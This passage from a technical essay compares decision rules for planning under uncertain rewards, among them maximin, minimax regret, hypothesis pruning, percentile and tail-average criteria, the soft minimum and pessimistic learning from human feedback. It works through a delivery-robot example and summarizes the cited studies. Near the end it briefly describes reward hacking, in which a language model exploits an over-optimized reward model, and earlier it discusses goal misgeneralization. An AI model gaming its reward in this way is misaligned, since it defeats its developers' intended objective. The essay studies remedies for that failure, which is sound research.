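With only A and B in the set, the largest regrets are 10, 6 and 24, and the robot takes the Detour. Adding C, the hypothesis that all movement does slight harm, doesn't change these numbers or the robot's choice. The maximin robot froze here because Wait scored zero under every hypothesis. But Wait has a regret of 10 under A, because the robot gives up a delivery worth that much.

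As with maximin, a new hypothesis can change the plan only if it makes the current plan's worst case worse. For C to make the robot wait, the regret of moving under C would have to be more than 10. Multiplying C by 20 does this without changing C's ranking of the plans. The plans' regrets under C become 0, 20 and 20, and their largest regrets across all the hypotheses become 10, 20 and 24, so the robot waits.

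Regret also improves on maximin when a single hypothesis makes every plan go badly. Under D, where the package contains urgently needed medicine, the regrets are 50 for Wait, 40 for the Detour and 0 for the Shortcut, and adding a constant to all of D's returns doesn't change them. With A, B and D in the set, the robot takes the Shortcut, because its largest regret is 24, under B, while the Detour's is 40, under D. If D were a disaster that the robot could barely influence, with returns of −100, −99 and −98, the regrets under D would be 2, 1 and 0, and the robot would stay with the Detour.

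Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, see this as an advantage of regret for planners, who often can't estimate costs that depend on the future but not on their decision. They also compared the two rules on random problems with two equally likely scenarios and three options, drawing every cost between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.329 with minimax regret and 0.343 with the ordinary worst-case rule. The gap is small, and the costs in both scenarios were already on the same scale.

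### How an extra option can reverse the choice

Suppose the robot could also race across the surface at full speed, for a return of 40 under A and −100 under B.

| Policy | Regret under A | Regret under B | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 40 | 4 | 40 |
| Detour | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| Shortcut | 30 | 24 | 30 |
| Race | 0 | 104 | 104 |

The robot now prefers the Shortcut to the Detour, although it has learned nothing about the surface and won't race. Under maximin, it would still choose the Detour because, as *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) points out, adding or removing options never changes how maximin ranks the others.

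The race raises the best return under A from 10 to 40, which adds 30 to every other plan's regret under A. Lowering all of A's returns by 30 has the same effect on a maximin robot. So regret cancels any constant added to a reward function's returns, but it introduces a shift that depends on which plans are available.

Anderson and Zachary prove that adding one specially designed option can make any plan the minimax-regret choice, provided that the plan is strictly best under some hypothesis. When A, B and C are all in the set, this applies to all three of the robot's plans. For example, adding an option that returns 30 under C and −100 under A and B would make Wait the minimax-regret choice, because the largest regret would then be 30 for Wait and 31 for both the Detour and the Shortcut.

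An option has this effect only if it would be the best one under some hypothesis. Driving down the stairs is never the best option, so adding it doesn't change any other plan's regret. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) adopts a condition of this kind from earlier work by Stoye. If, under every hypothesis, at least one old option is still among the best, new options can't change the choice among the old ones, though the planner may switch to a new one.

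The robot's change of mind is defensible, because if racing might earn 40, taking the Detour might give up 36. But if the designer forbids racing as too dangerous, the robot goes back to the Detour. It would never have raced, yet the ban has made it more cautious about something else. The designer has to decide whether forbidden options count when calculating the best return, and the user's wishes about the surface don't settle that.

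The same dependence matters in public planning. Anderson and Zachary describe how Britain's National Grid uses minimax regret, under the name "least worst regret", to decide each year which network projects to start. In one of their examples, three projects, X, Y and Z, have independent costs that add up. The rule selects only Y when all three are available, but selects both X and Y if Z is withdrawn. A firm could therefore influence the result by proposing a project that isn't selected.

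Comparing options two at a time can also lead to a cycle. Here are the returns of three routes under three hypotheses:

| Route | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Hypothesis 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Middle | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| South | 1 | 2 | 0 |

If only North and Middle are open, North's largest regret is 1 and Middle's is 2, so the robot chooses North. By the same reasoning, it prefers Middle to South and South to North.

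Replacing the maximum with another function of the regrets doesn't help much. Anderson and Zachary consider choices among at least three options, using any continuous function that never falls when a regret rises. They prove that if changing one option never affects the ranking of two others, the planner must be minimizing average regret for some set of probabilities. The best return under each hypothesis is a constant, so this is the same as maximizing average return. They also consider measuring each option against the median option instead of the best one. This reduces the influence of extreme options, but the median depends on how the designer counts the options.

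### Dividing regret by the range

Since regret keeps the scale of each hypothesis, a designer might divide it by the gap between that hypothesis's best and worst returns. But

(max J − J(π)) / (max J − min J) = 1 − (J(π) − min J) / (max J − min J),

so minimizing the largest relative regret is the same as maximin with range normalization. Multiplying C by 20 no longer has any effect, but even at its original scale C again leaves all three plans tied unless the stairs are an option. The plan now depends on the worst option as well as the best.

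### Experiments with bounded rewards

Regan and Boutilier (2012) give an early test of regret for uncertain rewards in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, first presented in 2009. They assume that the user can bound the reward, for example with a lowest and a highest possible value for each action in each state.

Minimax regret needs such a limit. If the set contained every positive multiple of A and B, all policies would tie, because no policy is best under both and regret under either could be scaled up without limit. Maximin with Wait set to zero could at least rule out the Shortcut.

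A bounded set can still contain infinitely many reward functions. The opponent also has more freedom than under maximin, because it picks a reward function together with a rival policy to compare the planner's policy against. Regan and Boutilier handle this with constraint generation:

1. The planner starts with a short list of pairs, each made up of a reward function and a rival policy. It uses a linear program to find the policy with the smallest maximum regret over the list.
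2. A second program searches the whole set for the pair that gives this policy the highest regret.
3. If this regret is no higher than the maximum from step 1, the policy is optimal. Otherwise the planner adds the pair to the list and repeats.

The second program is slow because it has a yes-or-no variable for every action in every state. Letting these variables take fractional values makes it much faster, with an average error in minimax regret of well under 10%. The delivery robot doesn't need any of this, because its hypothesis set is finite. It can compute the best return under each hypothesis and then solve a single linear program.

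In these experiments, the user answers questions of the form "is this reward at least b?", and each answer halves the gap between the bounds on that reward. Regan and Boutilier tried two strategies for choosing the question, each with both minimax regret and maximin. One always asks about the reward with the widest gap. The other gives more weight to rewards that affect the value of the current policy or, when the planner uses regret, the value of the rival policy it is compared with.

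The first experiment used 20 random problems with 10 states and 5 actions, so each problem had 50 unknown rewards. When the policies were chosen to minimize maximum regret and the weighted questions were used, maximum regret reached zero after fewer than 100 questions on average. At that point the policy was provably optimal, even though the remaining gaps added up to 67.8% of their original total. True regret is how much a policy loses compared with the best policy for the actual reward, and it was much lower for the regret policies than for the maximin policies. With the weighted questions, the regret policies came close to the best policy after fewer than 50 answers.

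The other test was a server-allocation problem, in which two application servers share three units of computing resources as demand changes. It had 90 states and 10 actions, so there were 900 rewards. After 200 questions, both maximum and true regret were almost zero. The regret method's questions had covered only 12% of the rewards, compared with 68% for maximin with its own weighted questions.

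These results favour regret, but they apply less to a robot that can't ask questions, because many of the gains came from asking better ones. The regret-based method even beat maximin on worst-case return, except at the very start, because the answers to its questions removed more of the relevant uncertainty. Better questions probably don't explain the whole difference in true regret, since the widest-gap strategy asks the same questions whichever rule chooses the policy.

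Maximin was also at a disadvantage in the random problems. Each reward had its own independent bounds, so maximin, like per-step planning, amounted to planning for the lowest possible rewards and ignored the upper bounds. Regret uses both bounds, because the opponent can set low rewards where the policy goes and high rewards where the policy it is compared with goes.

The experiments also avoided the problem of scale. Every bound was in the same units, so the user had fixed the scale before planning began. Regan and Boutilier suggest that users could instead choose between a sure outcome and a gamble. This is easier than naming a number, but converting the choices into rewards still requires two outcomes with agreed values to fix the zero point and the scale.

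### Later algorithms

Much of the later work has aimed at faster algorithms. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Oh and Kim, 2012) presents one that lists every policy that is best for some reward function in the set. The planner's policy needs to be compared only with these, because the opponent always chooses one of them for the comparison. The algorithm finds the region of reward functions for which one policy is best, then moves to the neighbouring regions. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of policies on the list, and it was orders of magnitude faster than an earlier method by Regan and Boutilier.

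*Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2020) breaks a policy's regret down into the loss from each action, assuming the best possible actions afterwards, so that a planner can minimize regret step by step. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes claimed that this method was exact when the uncertainty in each state and action is independent of the rest. Rigter withdraws that claim in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) and describes the method as an approximation.

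*Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* presents an exact algorithm for finite sets of decision problems, restricted to policies without randomness. With a limit of five minutes per problem, the algorithm proved its answer optimal on 9 of 13 test problems, compared with 3 for an earlier exact method. Preparing two policies instead of one often brought the regret close to zero, but someone must find out which problem is the real one before choosing between the policies. For the delivery robot, that would mean knowing beforehand whether the user minds damage to the surface.

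### Regret in recent work on learned goals

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses regret to stop an agent from learning the wrong goal. In one example, a mouse searches mazes for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner, so it may learn to go to the corner instead of the cheese. An opponent picks the maze and can move the cheese elsewhere whenever the mouse ignores it.

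They prove that a policy within ε of the smallest possible maximum regret is also within ε of the best return on any mix of the mazes. A policy within ε of the best average return in training may still pursue the wrong goal, if the right and wrong goals call for different behavior in at most a fraction ε of the training mazes. In their experiments, regret-based training was more robust than training on random mazes, but it sometimes failed too. They also show that maximizing the worst return can produce a policy that pursues the wrong goal when even the best policy does badly in some mazes, much as D made the maximin robot reckless.

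This work has only one true reward, so it never has to compare hypotheses with different scales. The method also assumes that the reward signal is reliable in the mazes where the two goals differ, but a robot that doesn't know how much a fragile surface matters has no such signal.

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) treat the reward itself as uncertain in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They train a language model on scores from a reward model, and the hypothesis set contains every set of scores that differs from the reward model's by at most δ in total across the possible responses to a prompt. All the hypotheses therefore use the reward model's scale, and δ is in the same units.

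For a small δ, the theoretically best policy gives the highest-scoring response. As δ grows, it spreads its choices over more responses, until all are almost equally likely. Suppose the delivery robot used this rule with A as its scores and δ = 30, just enough to turn A into B. It would take the Shortcut 51% of the time, the Detour 31% and Wait 18%. So great uncertainty doesn't make this robot stop, unlike the robot that uses Wait as the reference, but it drives over the possibly fragile surface about half the time.

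The training algorithm approximates this rule by adding a bonus to the reward. On one benchmark, the model trained this way peaked at 1.43 on a held-out reward, which stood in for true quality. Two standard training methods peaked at 1.27 and 1.20, and maximizing the worst-case return peaked at 0.79. Wang and colleagues set the starting value of δ using pilot runs, then increased it as the model moved away from its initial behaviour.

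## Which improbable reward hypotheses may be left out?

Minimax regret, like maximin, can give a very improbable hypothesis as much influence as a probable one. Pruning removes hypotheses with a low posterior probability before the planner finds the worst case. For example, if the posteriors are 0.7 for A (the surface is harmless), 0.299 for B (it is fragile) and 0.001 for C (all movement does slight harm), pruning could remove C and keep A and B.

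| Policy | A (0.7) | B (0.299) | C (0.001) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detour | 4 | 4 | −1 | 3.995 |
| Shortcut | 10 | −20 | −1 | 1.019 |

An averaging planner takes the Detour. The maximin robot waits if all three hypotheses are in the set, takes the Detour if only A and B are, and takes the Shortcut if only A is.

### Pruning by accident

A posterior over reward functions is often too complicated to list, so many planners draw random samples from it and take the worst case over the samples. This prunes the set without anyone deciding what to remove. A hypothesis with posterior p is missing from n independent draws with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so C turns up at least once with these probabilities:

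| Draws | Chance that C is in the set |
|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 2,000 | 86.5% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

Liampas plans from a sample of this kind. With 100 draws, the delivery robot would take the Detour on about nine runs in ten and wait on the rest, even though its evidence is the same each time. With 5,000 draws it would almost always wait, so a faster computer that allows more draws could stop the robot from making deliveries.

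A sample of n draws from the posterior usually includes hypotheses with probabilities well above 1/n and misses those well below it. Drawing more samples can help a planner that missed some combinations of dangers, but it also makes the sample more likely to include hypotheses like C. If the posterior is continuous, the worst case may keep falling without limit as the number of draws grows. For a plan whose return is normally distributed across the posterior, the lowest of 100 draws is on average about 2.5 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 5,000 is about 3.7 below.

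### Pruning on purpose

In the simplest deliberate rule, the designer picks a threshold t and keeps every hypothesis whose posterior probability is at least t. At t = 0.01, the robot keeps A and B and takes the Detour.

Another rule keeps the smallest set that holds a given share of the posterior. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, use it for an agent that is unsure how its world works. The agent's hypotheses are world-models, which predict both what it will observe and what reward it will receive. At each step, the agent

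1. ranks the world-models by posterior,
2. takes them from the top until their total posterior exceeds a number β,
3. finds the policy with the highest worst-case return over the models it has taken.

For the delivery robot with β = 0.95, this rule adds A, which brings the total to 0.7, then B, which brings it to 0.999, and stops. A hypothesis with posterior w is certain to be included once β is at least 1 − w, because the other hypotheses' posteriors sum to only 1 − w. For C, this threshold is 0.999.

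A third approach compares how well the hypotheses explain the evidence. *Learning Under Ambiguity* (Epstein and Schneider, 2007) models people who learn from experience without fully trusting any one probability. Such a person works out each theory's likelihood, which is how probable the theory made the observations, and keeps the theories whose likelihood is at least a fraction α of the highest. If A, B and C started out equally probable, their likelihoods are proportional to their posteriors, so B's likelihood is 0.43 times A's and C's is 0.0014 times A's.

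| Rule | Keeps only A (Shortcut) | Keeps A and B (Detour) | Keeps all (Wait) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold t | 0.299 < t ≤ 0.7 | 0.001 < t ≤ 0.299 | t ≤ 0.001 |
| Posterior share β | β < 0.7 | 0.7 ≤ β < 0.999 | β ≥ 0.999 |
| Likelihood ratio α | α > 0.43 | 0.0014 < α ≤ 0.43 | α ≤ 0.0014 |

Pruning by probability needs only rough probabilities, so it can be used even by someone who distrusts precise ones, which was the best argument for maximin. With a threshold of 0.01, the robot takes the Detour whether B's posterior is 0.02 or 0.9, as long as A is also kept and C is left out. An averaging planner's choice depends on whether B's probability is above or below about 0.2.

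The likelihood-ratio rule doesn't use prior probabilities when each theory is a single definite hypothesis, as here. So if the evidence fits C as well as it fits A, C passes the test at every α, even if its prior probability was low. In inverse reward design, where the designer's proxy gave no evidence about lava, a likelihood-ratio test would keep every lava weight, however extreme.

More evidence doesn't always shrink the set either. Epstein and Schneider rerun the test after every observation, and a theory that failed earlier can pass later. In one of their examples, a person draws one ball at a time from a series of urns. Each urn contains one ball whose colour never changes and four others that someone replaces between draws, and the person wants to learn the permanent ball's colour. If 60% of the draws are black and α is 0.001, the person's range of probabilities that this ball is black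 is wider after 20 draws than after five, because a longer record allows more explanations. A robot that used this rule could start to move and later freeze.

### Splitting a hypothesis changes the plan

Suppose the designer splits B into 40 equally probable versions that differ in why the user wants the surface intact. All 40 give the same returns as B. Each has a posterior of about 0.0075, so a threshold of 0.01 removes them all along with C. Only A is left, and the robot takes the Shortcut.

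The robot still assigns a 29.9% probability to the surface being fragile. It was meant to be cautious, but it now takes the risky Shortcut, whose average return is about 3 lower than the Detour's. A planner that maximizes average return would take the Detour.

Keeping a share of the posterior works better here. The hypotheses this rule leaves out have a total posterior below 1 − β, so at β = 0.95 it cannot leave out all 40 versions of B. It keeps A and 34 of them, and the robot takes the Detour. But the order in which it adds hypotheses still depends on how finely the designer divides them. If the designer gives more reasons for protecting the surface and so splits B into 300 versions, each version has a posterior just below 0.001, and C moves up to second place behind A. C then enters the set at β = 0.95, so the robot waits.

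The likelihood-ratio rule doesn't have this problem because it ignores the priors. Every version of B explains the evidence as well as B did, so either all of them pass or none does. But ignoring the priors also means that the rule cannot remove a far-fetched hypothesis unless the evidence counts against it.

The designer could merge hypotheses with identical returns before pruning. This would handle the 40 versions of B, but to merge versions that return −19, −20 and −21 for the Shortcut, the designer would also have to decide how similar two hypotheses must be to count as one.

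### Continuous hypotheses have no natural ranking

When hypotheses form a continuum, each one has probability zero, so a designer might rank them by probability density instead. The smallest set that holds 90% of the posterior is then the region of highest density. But density depends on the scale used to describe the hypotheses.

Suppose the Shortcut returns 10 − d, where d is the penalty for damage to the surface, and the other returns are the same as under A. Suppose also that d has a median of 1.5 and that its logarithm is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The Shortcut's worst return is higher than the Detour's return of 4 only if the highest d in the set is below 6.

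| Density measured per unit of | Highest d in the 90% set | Worst return of the Shortcut | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| d | 5.4 | 4.6 | Shortcut |
| log d | 7.8 | 2.2 | Detour |

The designer's beliefs are the same in both rows. Taking logarithms compresses the high values of d, which raises their density relative to the low values, so the set includes more of them. Both d and log d are reasonable ways to describe damage, and the user's wishes give no reason to prefer either.

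A designer could avoid the problem by removing the highest 10% of damage costs, because changing the scale doesn't change which costs are highest. This method sorts hypotheses by what they imply for the plan instead of by their probability density.

### Percentile criteria

Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, study rules that sort hypotheses in this way. A percentile rule scores a policy π by the highest number y for which

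P(J_r(π) ≥ y) ≥ 1 − ε,

where the probability is over the posterior for r. At ε = 0.05, the robot has a 95% chance of getting at least the policy's score. The Detour scores 4, Wait scores 0 and the Shortcut scores −20. Splitting B has no effect, because its 40 versions still give the Shortcut a total probability of 0.299 of returning −20.

The rule is easy to apply if the rewards have a joint normal distribution. Ruan, Chen and Ho (2023), in *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity*, write out this case. A policy's return is a weighted sum of rewards, so it is normal too, and its score is

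mean return − z × standard deviation of the return,

with z about 1.64 at ε = 0.05. Standard software can maximize this efficiently. For arbitrary distributions the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

One source of difficulty is that a mixture of two policies can score lower than either. Suppose two policies return 10 under every hypothesis, except that the first returns −100 under F and the second returns −100 under G. If F and G each have a probability of 4%, both policies score 10 at ε = 0.05, because the hypothesis under which each does badly can be left out. Choosing between the policies by a fair coin toss gives an expected return of −45 under F and under G. Together these hypotheses have a probability of 8%, which is too high to leave both out, so the mixture scores −45. Under maximin, by contrast, a mixture never scores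 lower than the worse of the two policies.

The example also shows that a pruning rule removes the same hypotheses for every policy, while a percentile rule ignores the worst 5% separately for each policy. If a set of hypotheses holds at least 95% of the posterior, a policy's return has at least a 95% chance of being no lower than its worst return over the set. That worst return therefore can't exceed the policy's percentile score, so planning for the worst case over the set is a more cautious version of the percentile rule.

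A percentile score depends on the posterior being right. Ruan and colleagues also consider a planner who knows the distribution of rewards only approximately and wants the score to hold for every distribution within a certain distance of the original. They prove that this is equivalent to using the original distribution with a different ε.

### Averaging the worst cases

The percentile rule does not depend on how bad the worst 5% is. If we multiply C by 1,000, so that moving returns −1,000 if C is true, the Detour still scores 4. Regan and Boutilier object that the percentile rule gives no bound on performance, although it can be less pessimistic than maximin.

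The method of Brown and colleagues averages the returns over the worst fraction of the posterior instead. For the Detour, the worst 5% consists of all of C and 0.049 of the probability on A and B, so its score is

[0.001 × (−1) + 0.049 × 4] / 0.05 = 3.9.

The Shortcut's worst 5% lies entirely within B, so it scores −20, and the robot takes the Detour. If C gives the Detour −1,000, the calculation becomes

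[0.001 × (−1,000) + 0.049 × 4] / 0.05 = −16.08,

and the robot waits.

This is maximin over a different hypothesis set. The tail average is the lowest average an opponent could produce by reweighting the hypotheses without giving any of them more than 1/0.05 = 20 times its posterior probability. C can get at most 2% of the weight, while B can get all of it. In the original example, Wait is the best plan only if C gets at least 80% of the weight, so C makes this robot wait only if the designer averages over the worst 0.125% or less.

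Leaving C aside, a robot that averages over the worst 5% prefers the Shortcut only if B's probability is below 1%, compared with 20% for an ordinary averaging planner. The designer still has to judge B's probability, but may find it easier to defend a claim that it is above 1% than a claim that it is above 20%.

To compute the tail average for a policy, Brown and colleagues maximize

σ − E[max(0, σ − J_r(π))] / ε

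over a number σ. For the Detour, the best σ is 4, which gives 4 − (0.001 × 5)/0.05 = 3.9. Treating σ as one more variable keeps the planning problem a linear program, so it avoids the computational difficulty of the percentile rule.

Brown and colleagues also maximize a weighted sum of the ordinary average and the tail average, with weights λ and 1 − λ. They tested it on a machine that ages through four states. In each state the owner can replace parts at a fairly predictable cost, or do nothing, which is cheap on average but occasionally very expensive, especially when the machine is old. They drew 2,000 reward functions and took the tail average over the worst 1%. At λ = 1 the best policy never replaced anything. At λ = 0 it always replaced parts in the oldest state and sometimes did so in the two states before that. Intermediate policies had a slightly lower average return but a much better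 tail average.

With 2,000 samples, the worst 1% is only 20 reward functions. C would be missing from 13.5% of such sets of samples. The robot would then take the Detour even if C gave moving a return of −1,000, because averaging the tail cannot account for a catastrophe that was not sampled.

Percentiles are also easier to estimate than averages over the worst outcomes. Ruan and colleagues simulated a choice between two actions, one better than the other by a fixed amount, using 1,000 samples per action. As the rewards became more prone to extreme values, comparing 10th percentiles identified the better action considerably more often than comparing averages over the worst 10%.

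### The soft minimum

A smoother rule scores a policy by

−b log E[exp(−J_r(π)/b)],

where b is a positive number in the same units as the returns. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive it for rewards in language-model training, and the argument works equally well for whole returns. The opponent can now replace the posterior p with any other probabilities Q, but pays for the change. The policy's score is the lowest value of

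Σ QᵢJᵢ + b Σ Qᵢ log(Qᵢ/pᵢ).

The second sum is zero when Q equals p and grows as Q moves away from it. The opponent does best by setting Qᵢ proportional to pᵢ exp(−Jᵢ/b), which shifts probability towards the hypotheses with low returns. Substituting this Q into the expression gives the soft minimum. As b grows, the penalty for changing the probabilities increases and the score approaches the ordinary average. As b approaches zero, the score approaches the worst return over all hypotheses with a positive posterior.

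Here is how the rules score moving. Wait scores 0 under all of them.

| Rule | Detour | Detour, with C multiplied by 1,000 | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 3.995 | 2.996 | 1.019 |
| Percentile, 5% | 4 | 4 | −20 |
| Tail average, 5% | 3.9 | −16.08 | −20 |
| Soft minimum, b = 1 | 3.86 | −993 | −18.8 |
| Maximin | −1 | −1,000 | −20 |

At b = 1, a single very low return almost determines the soft minimum, even at a probability of 0.001. Hahami and colleagues warn that estimates from samples are sensitive to such values when b is small, and suggest tail averages for distributions with heavy tails. For small samples they recommend the approximation

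mean − variance/(2b),

which is exact for normal distributions. Otherwise it can be far too pessimistic. At b = 1, it scores the Shortcut at about −93, although no hypothesis gives the Shortcut less than −20.

If some plan beats waiting on average, a robot that can randomize never freezes completely under the soft minimum, because a very small chance of taking that plan changes the returns so little that the score is almost the ordinary average. With the original C, the robot always takes the Detour when b is above about 0.6. Below that, it takes the Detour with probability about 1.66b and otherwise waits.

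### Shifts and scales still matter

For a given policy, the percentile, the tail average and the soft minimum depend only on the probability of each return. Splitting B into identical versions or describing damage on a logarithmic scale therefore does not change them if the designer keeps the same probabilities. If the designer instead gives every hypothesis an equal prior, splitting B makes B more probable, and no planning rule can correct for this.

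Shifting the returns under a single hypothesis still changes which plan the robot chooses. If we subtract 100 from every return under A, A makes up all of each plan's worst 5%. The tail averages become −100 for Wait, −96 for the Detour and −90 for the Shortcut, so the robot takes the Shortcut, as it did under maximin. The percentile scores equal these tail averages.

For the soft minimum, adding k to every return under one hypothesis has the same effect as multiplying that hypothesis's probability by exp(−k/b). At b = 1, lowering C's returns by 7 gives it as much influence as raising its posterior from 0.1% to about 52%. A careful estimate of C's probability is therefore of little use if the zero point of C's returns is arbitrary.

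Measuring every return against Wait removes the shifts but not the scales. Multiplying C by 1,000 doesn't change how C ranks the plans, but it changes the tail-average robot's choice from the Detour to Wait. The factor might mean that movement would be a catastrophe, or it might come from the units the designer used for C. A tail average can respond to rare disasters only if someone has decided what counts as a disaster on a scale common to all the hypotheses.

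### Rare catastrophes

Pruning may discard the hypotheses that worst-case planning is supposed to guard against. A probability threshold doesn't account for the stakes, so it treats C the same whether the user loses 1 or 1,000 from movement. Brown and colleagues similarly criticize percentiles for ignoring rare catastrophes beyond the cut-off.

Keeping every catastrophe in the set doesn't provide much protection, though, because waiting can be catastrophic too. Suppose C assigns −1,000 to all movement, and an equally improbable hypothesis assigns −1,000 to waiting and 4 to movement. A maximin robot that can randomize would move with a probability of almost one half, ignoring the 99.8% of the posterior on A and B. A robot that averages over the worst 5% scores the Detour at −16.08 and Wait at −20. The two catastrophes lower these scores by nearly the same amount, so the robot takes the Detour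 for the ordinary benefit of the delivery.

It is also possible to work out how much pruning can cost. Suppose the discarded hypotheses have a total posterior of δ, none of them gives the chosen policy less than −M, and its worst return over the remaining hypotheses is t. Its average return over the whole posterior is then at least

(1 − δ)t − δM.

If the robot discards C and takes the Detour, this is 3.996 − 0.001M, which is positive as long as M is below 3,996. So if a designer can rule out losses larger than that, discarding C can't make the Detour worse than waiting on average. If M has no limit, no positive δ is small enough to guarantee this. Keeping a fixed share of the posterior limits δ directly, which is another reason to prefer it to using a threshold. A threshold of 0.01 discarded 30% of the posterior when the designer split B.

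Cohen and Hutter set β very high because of this objection. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before, even one its designers never thought of. For any such event E, they consider a world-model that matches the true one until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. The agent's experience cannot count against this model before E happens, so its posterior stays at a fixed fraction c of the true model's. If β is high enough to keep this model in the set, any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero, the lowest possible value.

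The probability that the agent ever causes E without precedent is at most (1 − β)/(cw), where w is the true model's prior probability. If c is 0.001 and w is 0.1, β must be 0.999999 for this bound to be 1%. The result covers only events that a computer can recognize within limits on time and memory. The agent is also an idealization that nobody could run on a realistic problem.

With β that high, the agent may find that every action has a worst-case value of zero, in which case it lets a mentor, such as a human, decide. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often. Those results rely on the agent seeing its rewards, which also puts every world-model on the same scale from 0 to 1. The delivery robot has neither a mentor nor a visible reward, so at the same β it would wait indefinitely.

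## What happens when the hypotheses are reward models trained on human preferences?

The delivery robot's designer wrote down the returns under each hypothesis, but developers of language models usually learn rewards from people's choices. A person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and the developers train a reward model, a network that scores answers, to predict such choices. They then train the language model to give answers with high scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. If training goes on long enough, the language model starts to give answers whose scores are higher than they should be, a problem known as reward hacking or over-optimization. One proposed remedy is worst-case planning over several reward models that all fit the choices.

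### One free constant for every prompt

Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model. It gives the probability that a person prefers answer y to answer y′ for a prompt x as

1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)])).

The predicted chance that a person prefers one answer to another is 50% if their scores are equal, 73% if the first scores 1 point higher, and 98% if it scores 4 points higher. These predictions depend only on the difference in scores, so a developer could add any number c(x) to the scores of all answers to prompt x, and a different number for every other prompt, without changing them. Asking people to rank several answers doesn't determine c(x) either, because the usual model of rankings also depends only on differences. Comparing answers to different prompts would fix these numbers relative to each other, but a developer could still add the same number to every score.

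With one reward model, these constants don't affect the choice, because they shift the scores of all answers to a prompt equally. But suppose A and B are two reward models and the robot's three plans are three answers to a prompt. Subtracting 100 from A's scores leaves its predictions unchanged, but, as with the robot, only A then affects the choice. On the next prompt, a different constant might mean that only B does. The minimum over several reward models is therefore not well defined until someone centres each model by fixing its constant for every prompt.

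Averaging the models' scores avoids the problem, because the averaged constant shifts every answer to a prompt by the same amount. The problem remains if we penalize disagreement between the models, because the constants affect which answers they disagree about. Suppose one model scores two answers 0 and 2, and another scores them 0 and 4, so they disagree only about the second answer. Adding 2 to the first model's scores makes them 2 and 4, and the models then disagree only about the first answer.

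The problem is smaller if the developer takes the minimum over the returns of whole policies instead of the scores of single answers. A model's constants then change every policy's return by the same amount, the average of c(x) over the prompts, so the developer has to set only one number per model.

Reward scaling is less of a problem here, at least when all the models learn from the same people. The Bradley-Terry formula assumes a fixed noise level, so the difference between two answers' scores is the log odds that a person prefers one to the other, and the models share that unit.

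### Pessimistic maximum likelihood

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, apply worst-case planning to such data. They assume that an answer's score is θᵀφ(x, y), where the features φ are known and the weights θ are not. Ordinary maximum likelihood uses the weights θ̂ that make the observed choices most probable. The pessimistic version has three steps:

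1. The planner computes θ̂.
2. It keeps every θ close enough to θ̂ that (θ − θ̂)ᵀ(Σ + λI)(θ − θ̂) ≤ f². To get Σ, it takes the difference d between the features of the two answers in each comparison, and averages ddᵀ. The small number λ makes the matrix invertible.
3. It subtracts a reference vector v from all features and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case return over the weights it has kept.

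With n comparisons, f shrinks roughly as 1/√n. The constant in f is large enough that the set contains the true weights with a probability chosen beforehand.

The weights must also sum to zero and have a length of at most B. The first condition is meant to settle the free constant. This works when there is one prompt and each answer has its own feature, because the weights are then the answers' scores, which average zero. With other features, the condition can make an answer the reference point just because of how the designer wrote the features down. In one of the paper's examples, two answers have features (1, 1) and (1, 0), so weights that sum to zero always give the first answer a score of zero.

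The limit on length is necessary because without it the maximum likelihood estimate can grow without bound. If an answer wins its only comparison, for example, the fit keeps improving as its lead grows. The drawback of a generous limit is that f grows roughly exponentially with B.

When neither condition cuts into the set, the worst-case return of a policy with average features φ(π) is

θ̂ᵀ(φ(π) − v) − f · √[(φ(π) − v)ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹(φ(π) − v)].

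The first term is the estimated gain over the reference vector v. The second is a penalty that grows with distance from v, especially in directions that the comparisons did not cover.

### How the reference vector can change the choice

For a single θ, subtracting a constant vector v leaves the resulting policy unchanged, because every policy's return falls by the same θᵀv. In the worst-case problem, v shifts the returns under each hypothesis by a different amount, as a change of feature encoding does in inverse reward design. Zhu and colleagues' remark that the subtraction leaves the policy unchanged may therefore not hold there.

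The example with features (1, 1) and (1, 0) shows the effect. Let g be the first answer's estimated lead over the second, and let λ be close to zero. The formula then gives these scores:

| Reference vector | First answer | Second answer | Planner picks the first if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features of the second answer | g − f | 0 | g > f |
| Features of the first answer | 0 | −g − f | g > −f |
| Midpoint of the two | (g − f)/2 | (−g − f)/2 | g > 0 |

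If g is 0.3 and f is 0.5, the planner picks the second answer when that answer is the reference, and the first answer otherwise. When there is too little data to separate the two answers, the planner picks whichever one is the reference, as it did with the robot's plans. Using the midpoint as the reference penalizes both answers equally, so the planner picks the one that maximum likelihood prefers.

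The paper introduces v for a different reason, which is to keep the penalty finite. Both answers have a 1 as their first feature, so comparing them gives no information about that feature's weight. With v = 0, the first answer's penalty therefore grows without limit as λ approaches zero. Subtracting either answer's features prevents this by removing the shared feature.

### Where the most likely reward fails

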